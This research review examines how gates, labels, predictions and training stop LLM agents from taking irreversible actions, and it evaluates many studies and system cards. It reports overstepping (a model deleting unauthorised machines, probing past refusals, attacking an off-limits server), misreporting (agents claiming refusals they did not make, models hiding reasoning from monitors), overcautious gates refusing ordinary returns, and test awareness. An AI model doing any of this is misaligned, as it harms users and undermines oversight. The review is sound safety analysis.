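A gate has to judge each call individually, because an agent can know that some commands are permanent without recognizing that its next call is one of them. The gate can look up a label that somebody gave the tool in advance, search for an action that would undo the call, or ask a model to predict what the call will do.

### Labels written in advance

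Waghmare and Sufi's registry assigns each of 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers a class from R0 to R4. When an agent proposes a call, a program looks up the tool and checks the call's arguments against a list of rules, without using a model. Every tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a rule should lower the class only for a narrowly defined harmless form of the call. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

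The program followed its rules in all 738 checks, but the researchers had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks don't show whether the labels are right. The researchers had also drafted the labels with AI help.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the registry's labels with the protocol hints that servers already declare by converting the hints into classes. A tool with the read-only hint became R0. Any other tool that deals with outside entities became R4, and the rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Some of this difference is unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2.

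Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. This check was not independent, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them. Even so, only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

| Registry class | Tools in the registry | Hints gave the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
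| R0, no effect | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 73 of 98 | 30 of 34 |

Agreement is good for R0 and R4 and poor in between. The overall match looks worse than it is because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%. But a plain read/write rule already separates R0 from most of the rest, so the middle classes are where labels should improve on permission categories. The R1 row is the most worrying because R1 is the highest class that the gate lets through without approval, and Sufi gave 30 of those 31 tools a higher class.

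Many of the disagreements came from unclear definitions. The ratings depended on whether outsiders might see a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether a label should allow for possible failures. The AI system also made plain mistakes, such as proposing R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option for naming an output file.

Zhai and colleagues also rely on classes fixed in advance. They calculate a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for a whole task. The ratio depends on the tools configured for the task, so a developer can calculate it before the agent starts. This could help developers choose tools, but it is less useful for an agent with a shell, because all shell commands go through one tool.

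### What the labels changed in recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted how many times their gate would have required approval. The runs came from two public test suites. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. These suites have their own tools, so the researchers had to assign classes to another 106 tools.

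In the runs without attacks, the gate triggered about as many prompts as a simple read/write rule (1,904 against 1,895). In each of the 1,112 customer-service runs, the two triggered the same number. This is probably because the gate treats R2, R3 and R4 alike, so a change that is easy to compensate for gets the same prompt as a permanent one. Where few changes count as R1, the gate then behaves like a read/write rule. Letting the agent make R2 changes within a budget would show how the two differ, but the replay didn't include a budget.

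Automatic backups hardly helped in these recordings either. Only 15 of the 59 calls that added text to a file met the conditions for a private backup. Backing up those files would have removed only one prompt from the runs without attacks.

The gate did better than the read/write rule on attacks. The hostile instructions achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The gate would have required confirmation for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. But when the researchers treated opening a web page as an ordinary read instead of a possible disclosure, the gate also covered only 18. The improvement therefore came from a rule about what information might leave the system, which an operator could add to a read/write rule without using reversibility classes.

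### Searching for an action that would undo the call

*POLAR*, which appeared in October 2026, looks for a way to undo each call. For each domain, a person writes down how to reverse each tool's changes, using five types of relation. The system also keeps a record of the current state, such as the flights in a booking. It builds this record from the database and the calls already made, so the agent's mistakes about the state can't distort it.

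| Tier | What the relation means | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes the change | w |
| T2 | The same tool can undo the change while some condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | A further call makes up for the change at a named cost, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The call has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

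Here w is the author's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and "loss" is a number from 0 to 1 for the cost that compensation leaves behind. Before a call runs, the system works backwards through the changes the agent has proposed and assembles a sequence of steps that would undo them. The score of the sequence is the score of its weakest step:

score = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

where φ is the score of a single step. In the main experiments, the gate refused any change that scored below 0.80 or had no complete undo sequence.

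Suppose an airline's agent is about to move a passenger to a later flight. The tool for changing flights belongs to T3, because the agent can move the passenger back by paying any difference in fare. The developers haven't published the weights for individual tools, so assume a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the call goes ahead. If the agent also changes the number of bags, a T2 change with a score of, say, 0.99, the sequence still scores 0.855, the minimum of the two. If it also emails the passenger a travel certificate, that step scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and the gate blocks it.

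The result depends heavily on the loss. If the table's author set the loss for a fare difference at 0.40, the flight change would score 0.57 and the gate would block it. The real weights matter just as much. In one diagnostic run, every airline decision had at least one option that scored 0.50 or more, but only 37% had one that scored 0.70 or more. The gate blocked the flight-change tool more often than any other tool in the airline domain. No formula can settle how much a fare difference matters, and the passenger paying it may disagree with the table's author.

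Taking the minimum also ignores that longer sequences are less likely to be fully undone. Twenty steps that each score 0.99 still score 0.99 together. An omission in the hand-written table is more dangerous. If whoever writes the table records that cancelling an order undoes it but forgets that placing the order also notifies a supplier, the search will find the cancellation and approve the call. The system doesn't test the undo sequence before relying on it.

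#### Results on customer-service tasks

*POLAR* tests its gate on τ²-bench with six agent models in three domains, running each combination 150 times with the gate and 150 times without. With the gate, average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline domain, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker agents and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. In retail, the reward of the two strongest agents roughly halved, from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173.

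The retail losses may have occurred because the table puts returns and exchanges in T5, even though they are ordinary customer requests. The gate refused 150 returns and 103 exchanges attempted by one agent model, GPT-OSS-120B. It may be true that nobody can fully undo a return, but that's a poor reason to refuse a customer who has asked for one.

A higher reward also doesn't show that the gate prevented harm, because the reward measures how well the agent did its task, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. In another test, the developers switched off every way of undoing a change except T1. The airline domain has no T1 relations, so this version refused almost every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The difference is well within chance, which casts doubt on the value of the search and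 suggests that simply stopping a weak agent from changing bookings would have worked as well.

The developers also tried an adapted version of InferAct, which has a language model review each proposed change in the context of the conversation. *POLAR* earned more reward with all six airline agents, but InferAct did better in 10 of the 12 retail and telecoms combinations. A model that reads the conversation has evidence that the customer asked for a return, and a table of inverse actions doesn't contain that evidence.

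#### Undoing mistakes afterwards

Other systems put less weight on judging calls in advance and instead prepare to reverse mistakes. *POLAR* describes two. SagaLLM applies the saga pattern from databases to language-model agents. It generates a compensating action for each step while planning the work, and runs those compensating actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems through short transactions. It saves a checkpoint for each transaction and keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a severity score shows that the repair has failed, a separate undo agent reverses those actions.

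This approach suits server repairs, where the system can measure whether things have got worse. It needs a compensating action that works. No action can take back a sent email, so a gate still has to identify such calls before they run.

### Predicting what a click will do

A model can make a prediction about a website or command that nobody has catalogued. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested such predictions on 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators explored each site and gave every action one of three labels:

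- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, such as deleting an account or sending an email.

The HIGH label combines severity with reversibility, so the test doesn't measure judgements of reversibility alone. The two most important scores are accuracy, which is the share of all actions that a model labels correctly, and recall for HIGH, which is the share of HIGH actions that it labels HIGH.

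Without special training, even the leading models of early 2025 did poorly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 recognised between 26% and 51% of HIGH actions, depending on the test. Zheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 labelled actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it recognised rose from 20% to 76%. The gains varied with how familiar the websites were.

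| Test set | Accuracy before and after training | Recall for HIGH before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 27%, 85% | 14%, 86% |
| Social and entertainment sites, with no such sites in training | 38%, 75% | 22%, 67% |
| Other websites not used in training | 43%, 88% | 21%, 90% |
| New actions from the same pool of sites as the training data | 39%, 87% | 20%, 83% |

On social and entertainment sites, the trained model still missed a third of the HIGH actions. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because one risky action in twenty would get through.

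Models also raised false alarms because of how an action looked. Some labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH although it only led to another page, and did the same for steps in a passport application that had no effect until the agent pressed Submit. An agent made the opposite mistake with the `prisma migrate diff` command, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. In both cases, predicting correctly requires knowing what the system behind the button or command will do.

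### Giving a model clearer rules

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found much better results with newer models and narrower questions. Most of the 24 models were *decision models*, which return a probability for each question without generating text. Each model judged invented tool calls against 23 rules, covering actions such as permanently deleting data, force-pushing and messaging another person. Some calls were traps, including dry runs, moves to the trash and deletion commands that only appeared in the text of a note.

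A model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the violations but interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions when it was given a one-sentence definition of each rule. When the definitions also came with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, it detected 98.2% and interrupted 4.8%. The improvement largely held on scenarios written later, where detection rose from 84.6% to 95.6% and interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions.

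The high interruption rate came from small errors adding up. With the short definitions, Jev wrongly matched a rule only about 2.5% of the time. But it checked each call against 23 rules, and one false match was enough to interrupt the call. If the errors were independent, 44% of harmless calls would have at least one false match.

Strong models detected violations about as well when the examples omitted specific command names. They apparently knew what the commands did and needed to learn which actions counted as violations of each rule. A reversibility gate may therefore benefit more from a sentence explaining that moving a file to the trash isn't permanent deletion than from a larger model.

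Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a gate of this kind. Results would probably be worse in real use, for several reasons. Two AI models wrote and labelled the calls. The labels followed the detailed boundaries described in the examples, so a model given only the short definition could lose marks for interpreting it reasonably. The published totals combine all 23 rules, many of which have little to do with reversibility. In the main tests, the models saw only the call and a few facts such as the working folder, which is enough to recognise a deletion but not to know whether a backup exists.

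Ten models detected every violation in a set of 20 very long calls, but only 65% when Beno cut the calls off after 16 kilobytes. The set was small, but a gate that reads only the first part of a long script will miss a deletion at the end.

### Predicting delayed consequences

Some harm appears only several steps after the action that caused it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project works, but package managers and services that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system.

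In a system by Chen and colleagues, a model describes an action's immediate result and likely later effects, then compares these with written policies. If it finds too much risk, it returns the action to the agent with advice. The researchers report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. On one of them, agents also did up to 21.4% better at their tasks than with guardrails that consider only the present state. That benchmark consists of hostile instructions hidden in web pages, which the researchers class as short-term risks, so the results on it are little evidence that the system can foresee delayed damage.

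Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined whether such predictions themselves make agents safer. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could request a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based gate. The scores below are out of 100 and come from simulated digital work with rules about tools, data and information sharing.

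| Agent | Safety without predictions | Safety with predictions on request | Safety with the gate | Task completion without predictions | Task completion with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

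Letting agents request predictions made little difference, and two agents became slightly less safe. The agents requested predictions in only 25% to 47% of runs. The gate improved every agent's safety score, but three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised Gemini's share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33%, but lowered it for the other three agents.

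Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions. When they replaced the explanations given to Qwen with unrelated text but kept the verdicts, safety rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate blocked actions it should have allowed, safety rose to 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score is little use for judging a gate unless the researchers also report how much work the agent finished.

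They also tried running each action in a separate copy of the environment and using the actual result in place of a prediction. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, because knowing one action's actual result didn't prevent violations later in the run. Several models were much worse at detecting risks beyond the next action. Some had high overall accuracy but missed many risky steps, which is possible because most steps are harmless.

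These tests score broken rules rather than irreversible effects. But reversibility estimates have a similar problem because they also depend on later events, such as a colleague's edit to the same file. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as a reason to go ahead without further checks, and an overconfident reversibility estimate could have the same effect.

A tool call needs a check beforehand because an agent may misreport how cautious it was. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, documents agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

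### Which method suits which call

The right method depends on the tool. A label would have been enough at PocketOS, because deleting a volume through Railway's API was always permanent. An inverse search suits a small, fixed set of tools, such as an airline's booking system, where one person can write down every relation and keep the list up to date. Shell commands are too varied for either method, so a gate for them has to rely more on a model's prediction.

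Whichever method a gate uses, it has to resolve variables such as `$HOME` first.

### Calibration

To apply the earlier rule for when to ask, an agent needs a probability that somebody can undo the action. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 calls a 90% chance of recovery, people should be able to undo about 900 of them. But a calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a model that gives every call a 0.8% chance of being irreversible is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which calls to check.

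The methods above don't yet give calibrated estimates of reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi's classes have no probabilities. A *POLAR* score of 0.855 combines the author's confidence in a table entry with the size of a fee. Decision models do return probabilities, but Beno checked only whether they reached 0.5 and says the results don't establish calibration. Beno also cites TypedBench, a separate study that found a decision model was right more often than its probabilities implied.

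Checking the calibration of high probabilities takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, the agent should ask when the chance of undoing an action is below 0.976, so a model that gives 0.99 when the true figure is 0.96 would fail to ask when it should. Over 100 such calls, an operator would expect four failed recoveries instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck. Over 1,000 calls, the operator would expect 40 instead of 10, which is very unlikely to be luck. Grigorev's nightly restore is a real test of this kind, but at one trial a day it would take almost three years to reach 1,000.

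### Base rates and false alarms

Irreversible calls are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, which is 80 in 10,000. A detector that catches 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others would catch 72 of those 80 and miss 8. It would also flag 496 of the other 9,920 calls, so only 72 of its 568 alarms, or about one in eight, would be correct.

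| Recall | Wrongly flagged share of other calls | Irreversible calls missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 8 | 496 | 13% |
| 98% | 5% | 2 | 496 | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 8 | 99 | 42% |
| 98% | 1% | 2 | 99 | 44% |

Better recall prevents more losses but hardly changes how often an alarm is right. That depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, but also on how common irreversible calls are, so results from a test set can mislead. About 22% of the actions in Zheng and colleagues' dataset are HIGH. At that share, about 84% of alarms from the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be right.

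The 0.8% figure is uncertain because Claude assigned the labels. If Claude wrongly marked 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for about 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 calls it flagged. It could also have missed some irreversible calls. Operators should therefore estimate the rate for their own agents. The rate will be much higher for an agent that writes to customers than for one that edits code.

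Whether the alarms reduce the expected loss depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many alarms are false. In the earlier example, 2% of actions were mistakes, a permanent loss counted as 1,000 and asking a person counted as 0.5. Without a gate, the 80 irreversible calls have an expected loss of 80 × 20 = 1,600. If the detector sends its 568 alarms to a person who catches every mistake, the total falls to 444, with 160 from the irreversible calls the detector misses and 284 from asking. If the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, the total is about 1,690, worse than no gate. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 5%, the same reviewer would bring the total to about 1,490, slightly better than no gate.

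An alarm can also trigger a backup instead of a question to a person. At the earlier cost of 0.1 each, 568 backups would total about 57, and a false alarm would waste only some storage. A gate can therefore use a sensitive detector for overwritten files and deleted records, which can be recovered from a copy. Backups don't help with emails and payments. False alarms there take up a person's attention, so the detector has to be much more precise.

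## Training language-model agents to avoid irreversible mistakes

A gate is meant to block an agent's worst calls without changing the agent itself. Developers can also train the agent to make fewer of those calls. In early 2026, OpenAI began rewarding its coding models for leaving users' work alone. By September, its newest model did far less damage in the company's tests, though it is less clear what the models have learned.

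Training could produce an agent that avoids commands and situations it associates with damage, or one that accurately estimates how likely it is that somebody could undo an action. It could also produce *graded caution*, where the agent checks, backs up or asks more often as that estimate falls. Suppose an agent has to delete two folders, and only one has a backup. An agent that has learned only avoidance treats both deletions alike. An agent that has learned only to estimate predicts that one deletion is permanent but may go ahead anyway. An agent with graded caution deletes the backed-up folder and copies the other one before deleting it.

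Most tests of destructive behaviour count how often an agent does damage, so an agent that refuses to delete anything can get the same perfect score as one that is more cautious when an action is harder to reverse.

### A reward for leaving users' edits alone

OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. For example, an agent might find that a file no longer matches what it wrote and restore its own version, which erases the user's change.

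OpenAI reproduced this situation in the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026. While the model worked on a task, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits. GPT-5.3-Codex earned a reward if it did not revert those edits during the run. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool for the model to check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

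A model can earn the reward by following the rule "never undo a change I didn't make", without knowing whether anyone could recover the change. Git has a copy of any edit the user has committed, but an edit the user has only saved may be gone for good once the agent overwrites it. As OpenAI describes the reward, it doesn't depend on whether the edit was committed, so the model has no incentive to check.

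The simple rule is probably right for users' edits, since an agent shouldn't discard them even when git could restore them. But the rule wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a cloud volume or emptying the wrong database.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. According to secondhand figures, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. Even if these figures are right, they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because OpenAI gave its earlier models extra cautionary instructions during the test.

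### GPT-5.6 and the limits of the overwriting test

OpenAI dropped those instructions for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the models, explains that OpenAI trained them to avoid overwriting data even without extra prompting to be careful, so that they could work more independently.

OpenAI reports two scores for overwriting. The first measures only whether the model left the user's data alone, and the second also requires it to finish a difficult task. Sol, the largest model, scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the first and matched it on the second.

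A broader test gave a worse result. OpenAI took records of its employees' work with coding agents, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue it. Another model simulated the tools, so no real system was at risk. A monitor then graded the severity of each continuation from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

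In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when the model was used inside the company, which is good evidence that the simulation reflects real behavior. OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. It suspects that the model's greater persistence was part of the cause, and it noticed that the effects could be stronger when a system prompt told the model to keep going.

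In one case from real use, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed their worktrees, which are separate working copies of a code repository. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

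A model could pass the overwriting test every time and still make this mistake, because nobody was editing a file the model was working on. Estimating reversibility accurately might have helped, since `git status` would have shown whether the machines held uncommitted work. But the main fault was that the model deleted three machines other than the three it had permission to delete.

Soon after GPT-5.6's release, users reported that it had deleted their home directories. The only account of how OpenAI changed its training in response, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, is brief and unsourced. It reports that the company told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, tightened automatic checks on deletion commands and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. The instruction about variables addresses one known cause.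 The reinforcement learning could have a broader effect, but that depends on which situations OpenAI trained on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on an August update that introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but it includes no test of destructive actions. Codex stayed on the July versions at the time, so any retrained model must have reached coding users later.

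### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a large and varied set of examples showing how the company's written principles apply in practice, including what common sense means for an agent. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in training. It taught the model to take care over consequential actions and to follow a *confirmation policy*, instructions on when to stop for the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

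To test the result, OpenAI gave the models office tasks involving email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were designed to make mistakes likely, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused an outcome the user hadn't intended, with and without the confirmation policy in their instructions.

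| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have higher rates than the total, presumably because each covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur.

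Astra did much better than Sol, but the written policy alone also more than halved Sol's rate and eliminated its destructive actions. This test therefore can't show that training prevents deletions better than a clear instruction does. It does show an advantage for training on the other outcomes, because Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it in every row.

Astra's remaining failures are mostly of kinds that are hard to undo, including leaks and messages to outsiders. Leaks were more common than destructive actions, and the policy didn't reduce them. If Astra had learned to be more careful with less reversible actions, one might expect leaks to be among its rarest failures. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because leaks may also be harder for the model to recognise than deletions.

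OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a larger improvement on a benchmark of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Unintended outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra when OpenAI ran both models without the confirmation policy or Auto-review, its system in which a second model checks risky actions. With Auto-review on, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra. Adding Auto-review to the older model therefore removed about four fifths of its unintended outcomes, nearly as large a reduction as switching to Astra without Auto-review.

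OpenAI ran three of Anthropic's models on the same benchmark. Claude Fable 5 had unintended outcomes in 18.3% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. These are a competitor's measurements on a private test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* post for business customers, the company also ran the benchmark during Astra's training. OpenAI could therefore have favoured changes that raised Astra's score, even without training on the tasks themselves, while Anthropic could not do the same for its models.

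Better general ability may also explain part of the progress. According to gentic.news' *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, the rate of harmful side effects on a test of office tasks fell from 26% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026. Over the same period, the share of tasks completed rose from 43% to 89%. A model that interprets its task more accurately will pick the wrong file or recipient less often, even if it hasn't been trained to be careful.

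### How far the training carries over

A stronger test of training uses situations that are new to the model. OpenAI built two such tests after it finished training Astra, and a third that the training had not specifically targeted.

In the first test, Auto-review has just refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying much the same command. Astra never did. In the second, the barrier is a warning or an access error from the software the agent is using. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the third, the agent faces a very difficult or impossible hacking exercise, and a nearby server that it isn't supposed to attack holds the answer. Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

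Astra seems to have learned a fairly general habit of respecting limits. But all three tests measure whether the agent respects a limit somebody has set, and many irreversible mistakes happen where nobody has set one. For example, the agent that emptied a live database while comparing its structure had permission to run commands there and received no refusal or warning.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra's restraint depends heavily on how explicitly a limit is stated. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, including attempts to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs. An agent that relies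 on explicit limits may also fail to protect a database that its instructions don't mention.

Longer work is another difficulty. OpenAI also tested Astra as an always-on agent, which it calls a dot, that handles one task after another in the same workspace. What the agent is allowed to do often changes between tasks without anyone telling it. The monitor flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the first figure would imply about 14% for twelve tasks, so the agent may have become less careful as the work went on, although the difference could also be chance. None of the violations, which included editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into another, was severe.

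The smaller GPT-6 Sol improved less, and OpenAI describes its gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the test with warnings and access errors as modest. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for damage costing more than $10,000, but no other evidence supports the complaint.

### Fewer flags in 54,000 simulated tasks

OpenAI also repeated its simulation of employees' coding work on 54,218 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks, flags fell from 66 to 42 with GPT-6 Sol.

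Severity 3 covers much more than irreversible damage, so the numbers don't show whether deletions also halved. The examples OpenAI published for Astra involve access rather than deletion. In one, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Nothing was lost then, but the helper could later do permanent damage without asking anyone.

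A model that treats a task as a test may behave better than it would in real work, which complicates the comparison. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This is reassuring, but a model may have treated some of the remaining tasks as tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

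The other is that the monitor relied on that written reasoning to judge what the model was doing. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts and better at controlling what it writes, so some of the missing flags may reflect misbehaviour that the monitor failed to recognise. This matters less for deletions than for subtler faults, because a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action from the command alone.

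Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Its tests dealt with deception and sabotage, but the same problem affects any test of caution, since an agent may back up a database carefully because the situation looks like a test.

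### Comparing actions from the same saved state

An agent can learn from its ordinary work whether the action it took turned out well, but not whether another would have been better. If it deletes a file without asking and the user is satisfied, the record doesn't show whether asking would have wasted time or whether the agent was lucky. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the alternatives by returning to the same moment and trying each one.

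Their system, SURE-Act, sorts the agent's next step into four kinds:

- *Ask* the user for missing information.
- *Search* for information without changing anything.
- *Act reversibly*, by making a change that someone can undo.
- *Commit irreversibly*, by making a change that nobody can undo.

The researchers used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, and saved its state at 1,036 points. At each point they made a copy for every kind of step available. They forced the agent to take that kind of step for one turn, then let it finish the task in its own way. This gave 3,115 outcomes, which they scored as

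y = s − λc − ηr

where s is 1 if the task succeeded, c is the cost of the questions and tool calls, and r is 1 if the agent made a *critical error*, which means an irreversible action without the required authorisation. The weights λ and η determine how much cost and critical errors count.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete Sam from an address book that contains two Sams, with λ = 0.5 and η = 1. Asking which Sam leads to the right deletion at a cost of 0.4, so it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Searching recent messages also leads to the right deletion, at a cost of 0.2, so it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Deleting the first Sam without checking has a cost of only 0.1, but it is the wrong Sam and the user never authorised the deletion, so the score is 0 − 0.05 − 1 = −1.05. Searching is the best choice here, which can't be learned from a record of the agent asking.

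Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, the *controller*, on these outcomes. The agent itself stays unchanged. The controller reads the last twelve turns of the conversation, predicts s, c and r for each kind of step, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. A second part of its training compares pairs of steps directly. If step a scored higher than step b by a gap g, the penalty is

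max(0, g − (predicted score of a − predicted score of b))

In the example, searching beats asking by 0.1. If the controller predicts a difference of 0.03, the penalty is 0.07. The penalty falls to zero once the predicted difference reaches 0.1.

At first the controller intervened at every turn, but each recorded outcome came from forcing one step and then letting the agent make its own choices, so the outcomes don't show what happens when the controller keeps overriding the agent. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule. If the controller proposes the same kind of step three times in a row, it withdraws and the agent finishes alone.

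#### What the controller gained

Training on pairs raised the score of the chosen steps on recorded data by 0.0309 compared with training on outcomes alone. This result was less conclusive when the researchers allowed for similarities between tasks of the same family. In full runs, SURE-Act raised the overall score on ToolSandbox by up to 0.0575 with the small model Qwen3-4B, and the average score also rose with two larger versions. It beat decision rules adapted from two earlier systems, SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act, by 0.1506 and 0.1438, but Liu and colleagues did not test the complete systems.

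The gains persisted in 89 task families that the controller had not seen. That is some evidence of transfer, but only within one simulated environment. Results depended closely on how often the controller overrode the agent. Of the five stopping rules tested, only the chosen one still helped after the researchers gave each task family its proper weight.

The overall score mainly measures task completion, so a higher score is weak evidence that agents made fewer irreversible mistakes. The training data also contain few such mistakes for agents to learn from.

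| First step | Outcomes recorded | Share with a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1,028 | 4.3% |
| Search | 1,008 | 4.8% |
| Act reversibly | 861 | 3.4% |
| Commit irreversibly | 218 | 3.7% |

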